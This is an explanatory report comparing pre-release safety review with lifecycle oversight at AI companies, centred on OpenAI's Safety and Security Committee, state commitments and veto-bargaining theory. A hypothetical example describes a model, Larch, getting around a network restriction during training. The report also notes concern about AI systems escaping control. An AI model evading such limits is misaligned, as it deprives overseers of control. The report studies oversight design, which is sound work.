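# Safety review before release compared with wider binding oversight in AI companies

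## What the scope of an oversight body consists of

Several companies that develop artificial intelligence have set up bodies to oversee decisions that affect many people besides their staff and shareholders. One common type is a release review committee, which assesses the safety of a new model (the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT) before the company offers it to outside users. In some companies, the committee can delay or stop the launch. Other bodies have binding powers over other matters. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has agreed to carry out the rulings of an outside Oversight Board on individual posts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given a trust the right to elect some of its directors.

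An oversight body's scope is what it may examine and decide. Two committees with equally able members and the same formal veto will have quite different influence if one learns about a model when training starts and the other a week before launch.

### Kinds of body, and whom they answer to

Shareholders own a company, a board of directors governs it, and a chief executive runs it day to day. The directors set priorities, oversee risk and can replace the chief executive. They answer to whoever elects them, usually the shareholders, and they owe the company legal duties of loyalty and care. Many directors work only part-time, though, and Schuett, Reuel and Carlier point out in *How to design an AI ethics board* that directors rely on information from the managers they supervise.

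A board committee is a group of directors who take on a task for the full board, such as checking the accounts, and report back to it. The full board can normally enlarge the task or take it back. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that controls the for-profit company that builds and sells the models. That company is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a business whose charter also binds it to a stated public purpose.

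A management committee consists of employees or executives and answers to the chief executive. OpenAI also has one, the Safety Advisory Group. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's procedure for handling the most severe risks, this group reviews test results and recommends what to do. The company's leaders may accept or reject the recommendation, or decide without the group. Members of a management committee usually know the technology better than a part-time director does, but their jobs depend on the executives whose plans they review.

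An outside body consists of people who hold no post in the company. A contract or a special class of shares ties the body to the company, and its members answer to trustees or to one another. Schuett and colleagues describe Meta's arrangement, in which Meta funds a trust and appoints the trustees, the trust funds and manages a separate company, and that company engages the members of the Oversight Board. Being outside makes it easier for members to disagree with the company but harder to find out what is going on there, since they depend on public information and whatever the company chooses to share.

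Calling an oversight body "independent" does not show which kind it is. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the SSC would become an independent committee of the board. *OpenAI founds independent body*, an article on the German technology news site heise, describes the label as puzzling because the committee's members all sat on OpenAI's board, whereas the members of Meta's Oversight Board hold no other position at Meta.

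### The stages of a model's life

Training first adjusts a model's weights, the numbers inside it, until the model predicts text well, which can take months. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. During training, the company decides whether to continue or pause, and how tightly to confine a system whose abilities nobody yet knows.

The company's engineers test the model after training, and also test versions saved partway through. They measure what it can do, including harmful things such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

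The next stage is internal deployment, when the company's own staff use the model to write code or run experiments. This stage may last a few weeks before a launch, or it may be the model's only deployment if the company never sells it.

A model is released when people outside the company get access to it. The company can keep the model on its own servers and let customers send requests to it, which allows it to restrict access later, or it can publish the weights, which it cannot take back. After release, the company watches for misuse, adds features, changes who may use the model and for what, and eventually retires it.

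OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, uses a coarser division into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A company chooses where to put its checkpoints along this sequence, and it can move them. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers of the most capable models should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run, which would place a checkpoint well before release.

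### The five parts of scope

Schuett and colleagues organise the design of an ethics board around five questions: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its membership, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and its resources. Responsibilities, legal structure and decision-making determine a body's scope, while membership and resources determine how well it uses that scope. To compare the scope of different bodies, it helps to divide the three scope questions into narrower categories: stages, subjects, trigger, power and the parties bound.

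**Stages.** An oversight body may cover one or several stages of a model's life. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to every frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) that the company plans to release, and to major changes in the terms of access to an existing model. It also applies to some agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that only OpenAI's staff will use, if they substantially advance what such systems can do. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, leaves the Preparedness Framework in force. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the newer framework largely covers models deployed externally. Whether OpenAI's review covers internal models therefore depends on which framework one consults.

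**Subjects.** The Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. It defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In April 2025 OpenAI moved the risks of AI persuasion out of the framework and into its usage rules and misuse investigations. Reviewers could therefore apply the framework correctly to a highly manipulative model and have no grounds to object. Broad wording has the opposite weakness, because someone has to interpret it. The SSC's subject is "safety and security", and Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI has never publicly explained what it takes those words to cover, including whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

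**Trigger.** A matter can come before the body under a rule, such as a requirement to review every planned release, through an outside complaint, on the body's own initiative, or because the company chooses to refer it. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board for its policing technology, but in 2022 it announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board. Nine of the eleven members resigned. Schuett and colleagues warn that a board which can meet only at the company's request will be unable to respond properly to an emergency. Triggers get less attention than vetoes and probably deserve more, because a committee that can block anything on its agenda still can't block what others leave off it.

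**Power.** The weakest power is to advise. Advisers can publish their objections or resign, as Axon's did, but this gives them leverage only if people outside the company care. A stronger body can delay a decision until the company answers its concerns, or require mitigations such as a filter, closer monitoring or restricted access. Some bodies can halt the activity outright. The right to appoint and remove people does not stop any particular model, but it changes who will decide about the next one.

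**Whom the decision binds.** A decision is binding if the company has undertaken to carry it out. Schuett and colleagues think it very difficult, perhaps impossible, to make the decisions of an internal ethics board legally binding. An outside board can get a contract, but the worst legal consequence for a company that ignores a ruling is then liability for breach. The contract may also let the directors override the board. Rights under company law, such as the right of a class of shares to elect directors, are usually firmer. Scope also depends on which organizations are bound. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which records the terms on which the state accepted OpenAI's restructuring, describes the SSC's oversight as covering the nonprofit and its "controlled affiliates". A business partner with its own copy of a model would fall outside that phrase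 unless OpenAI controlled the partner.

### One model under two panels

A hypothetical company could put its model, Larch, under either of two panels. Both have the same five members and the same power to stop anything they review. The release panel meets when a product team files a plan to offer a model to customers. The lifecycle panel may call its own meetings and take up any safety question from the first day of training.

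Training starts in January. In March, engineers notice that Larch has found a way around a network restriction while working on practice tasks, and they must choose between pausing the run and patching the hole while training continues. The lifecycle panel can ask for the logs and order a pause. The release panel has no case to review because nobody has filed a launch plan. In May, the company gives Larch to its own researchers, with permission to edit the code that will train the next model. Again, only the lifecycle panel can attach conditions.

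The product team files its plan in August. Both panels read the same test reports, and either could demand a stronger filter or postpone the launch. In November the company decides to let customers retrain Larch on their own data, which can weaken the safeguards the panel required in August. The lifecycle panel can reopen the matter. The release panel's power to do so depends on its charter, particularly on whether "release" includes a large change in what customers may do.

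If the company never sells Larch and uses it only to help build a successor, the release panel will not meet about Larch.

The gap is a little smaller than this suggests. Engineers who expect a hard review in August have a reason to behave well in March, and the release panel can ask about the model's history once it has a case. But that influence lasts only as long as the company wants to launch. The lifecycle panel must follow many more decisions with the same five people. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a board's size should grow with its workload, and note that Axon's board held only two official meetings a year. A lifecycle panel that met that rarely could easily miss what happened in both March and May.

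### Board level, wide remit and binding power

Larch's story would have been the same whether the panel members were directors, employees or outsiders. A body can have a seat at board level, a wide remit or binding power without having the other two.

The SSC's history shows the difference. When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, directors led it and several employees sat on it. Its remit covered safety and security decisions across the company's projects and operations, but it could only make recommendations to the full board. In September, OpenAI gave it authority, alongside the full board, to delay a launch (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Only directors now sat on it, but it was still a committee of the board.

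Meta's Oversight Board sits outside the company, and its rulings bind Meta but cover only individual content decisions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group ranks below the company's board and cannot bind anyone, but its work covers some systems that OpenAI will never release, so its members may learn of a problem long before anyone who can stop a launch. In a progress report on its voluntary safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the group makes recommendations to leadership, while the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can hold back a major release until safety concerns are resolved.

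The table adds two bodies to those already described. Before the SSC existed, the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) reviewed OpenAI's models before deployment. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a group of researchers who advise the company on healthy use of its products. Anthropic's trust appears under its full name, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

| Body | Stages | Subjects | Trigger | Power | Whom it binds |
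|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSC (OpenAI) | Development and deployment | Safety and security | Management briefs it on major releases | Require mitigations, up to halting a release | OpenAI's for-profit company |
| DSB (OpenAI) | Before deployment | Safety of the model under review | A planned deployment | Clear a model for deployment | OpenAI |
| Oversight Board (Meta) | After someone posts content | Content on Meta's platforms | Cases it selects, including referrals from Meta | Overrule a content decision | Meta |
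| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic) | None directly | Membership of the board of directors | The election or removal of a director | Elect and remove some directors | Anthropic |
| Expert Council on Well-Being and AI (OpenAI) | Product design and use | Healthy interaction with AI | OpenAI consults it; members can raise questions | Advise | Nobody |

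## What OpenAI's safety committee is authorised to do

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) began in May 2024 as an advisory group that included the chief executive. Under commitments OpenAI made to two state governments in October 2025, it is a committee of the nonprofit with a right to approve the for-profit company's safety decisions. OpenAI has not published the two documents that define the committee's powers most precisely.

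### From advice to the power to delay a launch

OpenAI announced the committee on 28 May 2024, shortly after it began training a new frontier model. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Five senior employees joined them, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and alignment science. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June when he became a director.

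The committee's first job was to spend 90 days examining OpenAI's safety processes and then recommend changes to the full board. Altman's position was awkward because he ran the company under review, sat on the committee and, as a director, had a say in whether to adopt its recommendations. The employees on the committee led some of the teams whose work it was judging, but their presence also let the directors question people who knew the models at first hand.

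After the 90 days, OpenAI restructured the committee. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Altman, Taylor and the employees were no longer members. Management would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and the committee would receive regular technical reports, including some on monitoring after release. It would also approve a new company-wide framework defining what a model must achieve before launch.

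OpenAI wrote that the committee would exercise its new authority over launches "along with the full board". It is unclear from this wording whether the committee can delay a launch by itself or needs the board to agree. If it needs the board's agreement, Altman still has a vote on the delay.

The nonprofit's directors may have specified the committee's authority in a resolution they adopted on 15 September 2024, the day before the announcement. They adopted it by unanimous written consent, which means that all the directors signed it instead of voting at a meeting. OpenAI has kept the resolution private, although both states later relied on it when they described the committee's authority.

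### The commitments to California and Delaware

Until 2025 OpenAI could change the committee's powers as it liked. That year it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object to its restructuring, because they protect the public's interest in charities and OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California. The nonprofit's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity.

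Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the restructured OpenAI with its earlier structure and with its first proposal. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit had management-level control of the whole business. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to let the new for-profit company, the PBC, run everything, while the nonprofit did charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The attorneys general obtained 20 concessions. The nonprofit now appoints the PBC's directors and keeps a veto over safety and security, but it no longer manages the rest of the business. The SSC has therefore become the nonprofit's main means of stopping a particular decision, and which decisions it can stop depends heavily on what counts as "safety and security".

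The California Attorney General and OpenAI recorded the terms in a memorandum dated 27 October 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), published the next day, lists matching commitments. Paragraphs 8 to 11, 14 and 24 of the California memorandum matter most for the committee.

Under paragraph 8, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security issues. Directors of an ordinary PBC have to balance the two. The rule belongs in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, which makes it firmer than a company policy. It expressly covers everything the SSC's members do in that role, so it applies to any subject the committee takes up. It applies to other subjects only if the PBC's directors recognise a safety issue themselves. Not For Private Gain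 regretted that the rule does not extend to other decisions in which profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

Paragraph 9 keeps the SSC inside the nonprofit and requires the nonprofit and the PBC to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions relating to safety and security. "Effective" could mean that the PBC may not act until the committee agrees, or only that the committee can in practice prevent an action it dislikes. The difference is large, because under the second reading the PBC would not have to ask, and the committee would have to find out about an action before it could object. The right must also be consistent with the practice before the restructuring, which outsiders don't know. California's attorney general is entitled to see the contract and any material amendment, but the public has not seen it. Not For Private Gain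 reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had revealed nothing about the right, including whether it remained in place.

The committee's chair gets most of his information under paragraph 10. He must be a director of the nonprofit and not of the PBC, but he may observe every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees. He receives whatever the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about AI safety and security. This is good access by the standards of outside oversight, but only the chair has it, and it covers only what management brings to the PBC's directors. If engineers notice a problem and nobody reports it upward, the chair will not learn of it through these rights.

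The committee's best-known power, set out in paragraph 11, is to require mitigations, up to and including a halt to the release of a model or AI system, even where the applicable risk thresholds would permit release. These thresholds are levels of dangerous capability at which OpenAI's rules require extra safeguards. The committee does not have to show that a model has crossed one, so it could, for example, hold back a highly manipulative chatbot even though OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion in its Preparedness Framework.

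Paragraph 11 does not include the words "along with the full board", so read literally, it lets the committee act alone. But it describes an authority the committee "has and will continue to have", so California may have only recorded an existing power in clearer terms. It is impossible to tell without the 2024 consent.

The nonprofit must also give California advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but paragraph 11 doesn't require the state's consent or set a minimum notice period. Elsewhere in the memorandum, the nonprofit promises 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control of the PBC or a change to its mission. Abolishing the committee's power to halt releases would seem to break the promise that the committee will continue to have it. There is less protection against subtler changes, such as narrowing the definition of "major release" in the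 committee's briefings.

Disputes between the memorandum's parties, the attorney general and the nonprofit, go to the Superior Court in San Francisco under paragraph 24. An employee who believed that the company had ignored the committee could complain to the attorney general, but the memorandum creates no right for employees to sue. It also sets no fine, and a lawsuit would probably take longer than a product launch. Even so, the attorney general can go to court over OpenAI's promise to preserve the committee's powers, which is unusual backing for a committee of directors.

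Paragraph 14 concerns the overlap between the two boards and sets a one-year deadline for reducing it.

### How far "development" reaches

The SSC's agreed remit is wider than its usual description as a body that can hold back a launch. The California Attorney General quoted the 2024 consent as giving it oversight of safety and security processes and practices "with respect to model development and deployment". The approval right in paragraph 9 covers the PBC's actions in the same area.

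"Development" ordinarily includes the training run and the restrictions on a model under test, and "deployment" can include internal deployment. If the SSC had overseen the hypothetical model Larch, it could have asked about the network restriction in March and the researchers' use of the model in May.

It is less certain whether the committee could have ordered a pause in March. The measures in paragraph 11 go "up to and including" a halt to release, and the company's lawyers could argue that this is the strongest step available. The committee's lawyers could answer that paragraph 9 separately gives it the power to approve safety-related actions during development, and that resuming a risky training run is such an action.

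The committee's side of this argument looks stronger, because OpenAI already treats some training decisions as safety decisions. Under its framework, the company should halt further development if a model reaches the highest capability level before adequate safeguards have been specified. In September 2026, it also called for safety documentation before frontier reinforcement learning continues. It would be strange if the safety committee had no say over a step that the company wants to make conditional on safety evidence. However, the contract is unpublished, and its terms could decide the question for either side.

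### What the commitments leave open

The California paragraphs do not mention starting, pausing or stopping a training run. They also do not require the company to tell the SSC when a run begins or when a model under test does something unexpected. If the committee has those rights, they come from the general wording on development, the 2024 consent or the contract.

The memorandum is almost as vague about money and staff. Under paragraph 13, the PBC must give the nonprofit the personnel, technology and other support that it reasonably requires, without charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. This right is strong, but it belongs to the nonprofit as a whole and guarantees the SSC no budget or minimum staff. The memorandum also doesn't expressly give the committee a say in how much the PBC spends on safety research or who leads its safety teams.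 A deep cut to a safety team might count as a PBC action relating to safety, depending on how OpenAI interprets that phrase.

In September 2026, the campaign Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone specifically to help oversee the PBC, although it had hired people to make grants. The SSC's members are part-time directors. The campaign also cites testimony by Taylor, who chairs both boards, at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI. Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the PBC as the part that does AI research and "ensures safety". He was answering a question about staff for safety research, so his words are weak evidence of how he sees the committee. The lack of visible staff is the more serious complaint, because a committee with a broad right to information needs people who can read the logs and notice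 what a management briefing has left out.

The memorandum also does not oblige anyone to publish the SSC's decisions, its reasons or even the number of models it has reviewed, although the PBC must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Most of what the public knows about the committee's use of the power comes from the same trial, where Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested two delays.

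The memorandum also does not specify how many members the committee must have, how many must attend, or whether a single member can demand documents or call a meeting. These details matter because a committee of four can deadlock, and without a rule for ties, a deadlock might let a launch go ahead.

### Who decides under the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's commitments to the states describe what the Safety and Security Committee may do. The committee is much less prominent in the Preparedness Framework, which describes how an ordinary decision moves through the company.

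OpenAI uses two capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through an existing route, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. Such a model needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model reaches "Critical" if it could create a kind of threat with no ready precedent. It then needs safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

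The process starts with automated tests. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, the management committee that advises on severe risks. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and may ask for deeper tests, such as laboratory studies or attacks by outside experts. If the model needs safeguards, a Safeguards Report sets out how severe harm could happen, what protects against it and what risk remains. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or different terms of release. It sends its recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates.

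| Decision | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | SSC and board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the framework covers a model | Settles unclear cases | No separate role stated | No separate role stated |
| Whether a model has crossed a threshold | Assesses the evidence and recommends next steps | Makes the final decision | SSC can review it and require reports |
| Whether the safeguards are sufficient | Assesses them and recommends next steps | Makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk | SSC can review it; the board may reverse it |
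| Whether to deploy | Recommends | Makes the final decision | SSC can review it; the board may reverse it |
| Whether to change the framework | Reviews the proposal and recommends | Makes the final decision | No separate role stated |

The chief executive has much influence over this process. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risk. That is sensible for a company that releases products often, but it biases the group against recommendations that would disrupt releases. Employees may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and they may report suspected violations, but the framework itself describes no direct route from them to the SSC.

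The framework and the memorandum are hard to reconcile. Under the framework, management decides and the SSC can review the decision afterwards. An approval right, if it means what it appears to mean, would involve the committee before the decision. The framework also lets the board reverse decisions, while the memorandum lets the SSC itself halt a release. When OpenAI wrote the framework in April 2025, "the Board" could only mean the nonprofit's board. There are now two boards, and Not For Private Gain criticises OpenAI for leaving the text unchanged.

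If the memorandum and the framework directly conflict, the memorandum should prevail, because it contains promises OpenAI made to a state, while OpenAI can change the framework by itself. This could matter if competition tightened, because the framework allows OpenAI to lower its required safeguards after a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and stay more protective than the rival. The SSC could still refuse a release under the lowered safeguards, because its power does not depend on the thresholds or the safeguards attached to them.

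It is less clear who approves the rules themselves. In September 2024 OpenAI promised that the SSC would approve the new safety framework. Under the update procedure in the 2025 text, changes go from the Safety Advisory Group to leadership, with no mention of SSC approval. The committee may have approved that version anyway, and could use paragraph 9 to claim a say over the next one, but staff reading the procedure would not learn that they needed its consent.

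OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, so the next version is already late by its own standard. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet that threshold for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported the same day, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a revision was under way. OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. No new framework appears among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page, so the April 2025 division of roles seems to be still in force.

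The Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's newer rulebook for legal compliance, does little to protect that division. Breaching it can bring penalties under California law, but Not For Private Gain points out that it doesn't include the older Preparedness Framework's rule that the Safety Advisory Group handles threat models, threshold decisions and safeguard reviews. OpenAI could therefore reduce the group's role in the Preparedness Framework without breaching the Frontier Governance Framework.

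### Two boards with mostly the same directors

All of this depends on the nonprofit being willing to overrule the PBC. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign against the restructuring, doubted it would be. When the restructuring closed, the boards were identical except for Kolter, who sat only on the nonprofit's, so nonprofit directors who wanted to discipline the PBC's board would mostly have to discipline themselves. Hedley argued in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* that this overlap significantly undermined the nonprofit's power to hire and fire the PBC's directors.

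The campaign Not For Private Gain developed this objection, arguing that the two roles carry different duties to different people and that even conscientious directors may struggle to remember which role they are in. If their main loyalty is to the PBC, it argued, the power to replace the PBC's directors is effectively meaningless.

The PBC's other shareholders also have some power over its board. A two-thirds shareholder vote can remove directors, although the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit held 26 per cent of the common equity after the restructuring. If votes followed shares and the nonprofit opposed a removal, the others would need about nine tenths of the remaining votes, so such a removal is unlikely for now. It would become easier if new share issues diluted the nonprofit's stake.

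Todor Markov, another former employee, partly answered the overlap objection by telling Obsolete that the nonprofit's directors owe a legal duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce. The memorandum adds annual training for directors who sit on both boards, though the PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give it. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* goes much further than Markov, calling the arrangement "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today".

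Paragraph 8 gives the defenders a better argument than either of these. It requires directors to put the mission first on both boards in matters of safety and security, so the two roles no longer carry conflicting legal duties on those matters. The overlap is therefore a bigger problem for the nonprofit's general control of the company than for the SSC's work. The SSC can also stop a release without removing anyone from the PBC's board.

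A director with a legal duty still faces other pressures. Obsolete noted that the directors Taylor, D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi each ran businesses that were OpenAI customers or stood to benefit from its commercial activity. D'Angelo sits on the SSC. The nonprofit also gains when the company grows, and it will receive additional shares if the PBC's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain worried that this could bias the committee towards speed, and a director who sits only on the nonprofit's board would feel that pressure too.

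### The second nonprofit-only director and the current members

Kolter's position partly answers the overlap objection, because he runs the committee but has no seat on the PBC's board. Under paragraph 14, another director would also serve only on the nonprofit's board within one year. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, which put the deadline in late October 2026.

OpenAI acted on the requirement fairly late. In July 2026 it added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards, which did not help meet the requirement. Both run companies that OpenAI profiles as customers. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board and to the SSC. He attends PBC board meetings as a non-voting observer. His statement about joining appeared on 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline.

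The appointment satisfies the commitment as described by the Delaware Department of Justice, which requires at least two nonprofit directors, including the SSC's chair, who do not serve on the PBC's board. California's version calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair. If "current" refers to October 2025, when the parties signed, a newcomer would not count and one of the existing directors would have had to leave the PBC's board. That reading is possible but strained, because it implies that a director who had never sat on the PBC's board is less useful than one who had just left it. OpenAI has very probably met the deadline in both states, although neither attorney general appears to have confirmed this publicly.

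Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to align advanced AI with human interests. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

Christiano's appointment brings technical knowledge that the committee lost when the employees left in 2024, though Kolter is a machine learning specialist too. Inside Philanthropy, a news site about charitable giving, still lists D'Angelo, the only director remaining from the board that removed Altman in 2023, as a member of the committee. Nakasone and Seligman were members in September 2024 and remained on the nonprofit's board in October 2025. OpenAI does not seem to have published a full membership list since Christiano joined. If both are still on the committee,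 it has five members, two of whom sit only on the nonprofit's board. Under a simple majority rule, those two would need at least one vote from a director who also sits on the PBC's board to stop a release.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. He stressed that these figures were subjective, and that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices. His main worry is that AI systems will soon take over AI research and improve their successors very quickly. Much of that could happen inside a company before it releases anything, so the committee would need its authority over development to respond. Christiano says a company may have to slow development, among other steps.

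## What a veto at release can achieve in theory

Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have modelled situations in which one party makes proposals and another can reject them, mostly in budgeting, legislatures and ordinary firms. Their results show what determines whether a veto changes what a company releases or has almost no effect.

### A take-it-or-leave-it proposal

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies local referendums on public spending. An official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget, which voters can approve or reject but not amend. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level set by law, such as last year's budget or zero. The official wants to spend as much as possible and knows what voters will accept, so he proposes the largest budget that a majority likes at least as well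 as the fallback. That budget is larger when the fallback is worse for voters.

Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. Voters will pay more for a new bridge if the old one is in bad condition, and if it is bad enough, they will approve a bridge so expensive that all of them would have preferred a cheaper one. Romer and Rosenthal also warn budget reformers that if a programme's funding drops to zero unless legislators renew it, and nobody wants to lose the programme, the agency running it can ask for more.

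A release committee with only a veto is in the voters' position. Management proposes a model with certain safeguards, and the committee approves or rejects it.

The following example uses invented numbers. Each release has a safety level, s, from 0 to 10. The committee considers 8 ideal, because further safeguards would burden users more than the added safety is worth. Its payoff from a release is -|s-8|, so it loses a point for every step away from 8. Its payoff from no release is -3, because a useful model then goes unused. Management prefers a level of 2. Its payoff is 10-|s-2| from a release and 0 from no release.

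The committee will approve any release that gives it at least -3, which means any s of 5 or more. Management prefers the acceptable level closest to 2, so it offers s=5. The committee gets -3, the same as if it had refused, and management gets 7. The veto still helps, because without it management would have released the model at s=2.

Now suppose the committee can require mitigations as a condition of release. It sets the safety level, and management can only comply or abandon the launch. If the committee requires s=8, management's payoff falls to 4, but abandoning the launch would give it 0, so it complies.

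Finally, suppose refusal means a loss of 6 for the committee instead of 3, perhaps because hospitals are waiting for the model. With only a veto, the committee now accepts anything from 2 upwards, so management offers its own favourite, s=2. If the committee can require mitigations, the result is still 8.

| Committee's power (illustrative numbers) | Safety level if refusal costs 3 | Safety level if refusal costs 6 |
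|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Bare veto | 5 | 2 |
| Can require mitigations | 8 | 8 |

OpenAI's SSC has the stronger of these powers on paper. How much it gains from that power depends on three conditions assumed in the example.

The committee must make the final offer. If management can reply "5 or nothing", a committee that loses 6 by refusing will settle for 5. Management must also want the launch at the required level. If it could get a payoff of 5 by keeping the model for internal use, it would abandon the launch rather than accept any level above 7, so the committee would do best to ask for 7. Finally, the required level must be achievable at release. If decisions during training mean that no filter or access rule can raise s above 4, a committee that loses 6 by refusing will accept 4.

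In these cases, the committee refuses a launch only when training has capped s at 4 and the loss from refusal is just 3. Otherwise, management works out what would fail and doesn't propose it. A committee that has never blocked a launch may therefore have raised the safety level from 2 to 5 or had no effect, and counting its refusals can't show which.

Romer and Rosenthal's result assumes that the proposer knows the voters' preferences, that there is a single vote, and that the proposer cannot change the fallback. In a later essay, *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (2012) acknowledged that the model imposes "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. The assumption about the fallback fits a company especially badly, because management can make refusal more damaging by announcing a release date or signing customers. A bare veto may therefore be weaker in a company than in a referendum.

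The committee does better if management is unsure which proposals it would veto. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) covers the case where the proposer has this uncertainty and can offer a menu instead of a single option. If the veto holder is more likely to want a small change than a large one, the proposer's best strategy can be to offer everything between the status quo and his own ideal. The veto holder then often gets exactly what she wants. The proposer offers less choice when he expects her to agree with him. A committee made up mainly of the company's own directors would have little of this advantage, because management knows their views well.

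*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) points out that a proposer who can make repeated offers learns from a rejection and may revise the next one. A company can usually bring a rejected launch back a few weeks later, so the committee loses less by refusing than it would if refusal ended the model for good. But management also learns how little it has to concede.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

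In the veto model, the committee knows how safe the proposed release is. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, studied what happens when the person with the right to decide knows less than the person making the proposal. They called the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority".

In their model, a principal and an agent face several possible projects whose value neither of them knows at first. Each puts effort into investigating and either learns everything or learns nothing. The principal becomes informed with probability E and the agent with probability e. An informed principal picks her own favourite. If only the agent is informed, she approves the project he recommends, because choosing blindly could be disastrous and his favourite is usually worth something to her. Before subtracting the cost of her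 effort, her expected payoff is

E × B + (1 - E) × e × α × B

Here B is what her favourite project is worth to her, and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that value she can expect from the agent's favourite.

Suppose the committee is the principal, with E=0.2, and management is the agent, with e=0.9. The committee makes its own decision in 20 per cent of cases and follows management's recommendation in 72 per cent. In the remaining 8 per cent, neither knows enough to act. The committee therefore has real authority in only a fifth of cases, although it has formal authority in all of them.

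Aghion and Tirole found several things that reduce E. A principal who supervises more people has less attention for each. A principal who must decide quickly investigates less, and if she trusts the agent enough, she approves without checking. Aghion and Tirole also remark that company directors and outside thesis examiners who get involved only when the documents arrive usually have to approve them. A committee that first heard about Larch, the hypothetical model, in August would be in much the same position, however strong its veto.

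Intervening late can also make some faults not worth correcting. Aghion and Tirole consider a case where the agent may start a project without permission and the principal can stop it later, but loses something by doing so. She stops it only if its faults would harm her more than stopping it would. A committee could therefore sensibly approve a release in August despite a modest flaw that it would have told engineers to fix in March.

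This seems to favour giving the committee more power earlier, but more power can also reduce what people tell it. In the same model, the agent may have information that would make the principal's own investigation easier. He shares it only if he expects to do better when she is informed. Let β be the fraction of his best outcome that he expects when she chooses, and let e be his own chance of being informed. He shares the information if β is greater than e. With illustrative values of β=0.5 and e=0.9, he withholds it. An agent whom nobody can overrule has no such reason to withhold information. A committee with a strong veto over people whose aims differ from its own therefore needs direct access to logs and test results, because it cannot count on those people to volunteer what they know.

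Trust can have a similar effect. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023), a proposer controls what evidence the veto holder sees. If she would accept his ideal proposal based on what she already believes, he does best to show her nothing.

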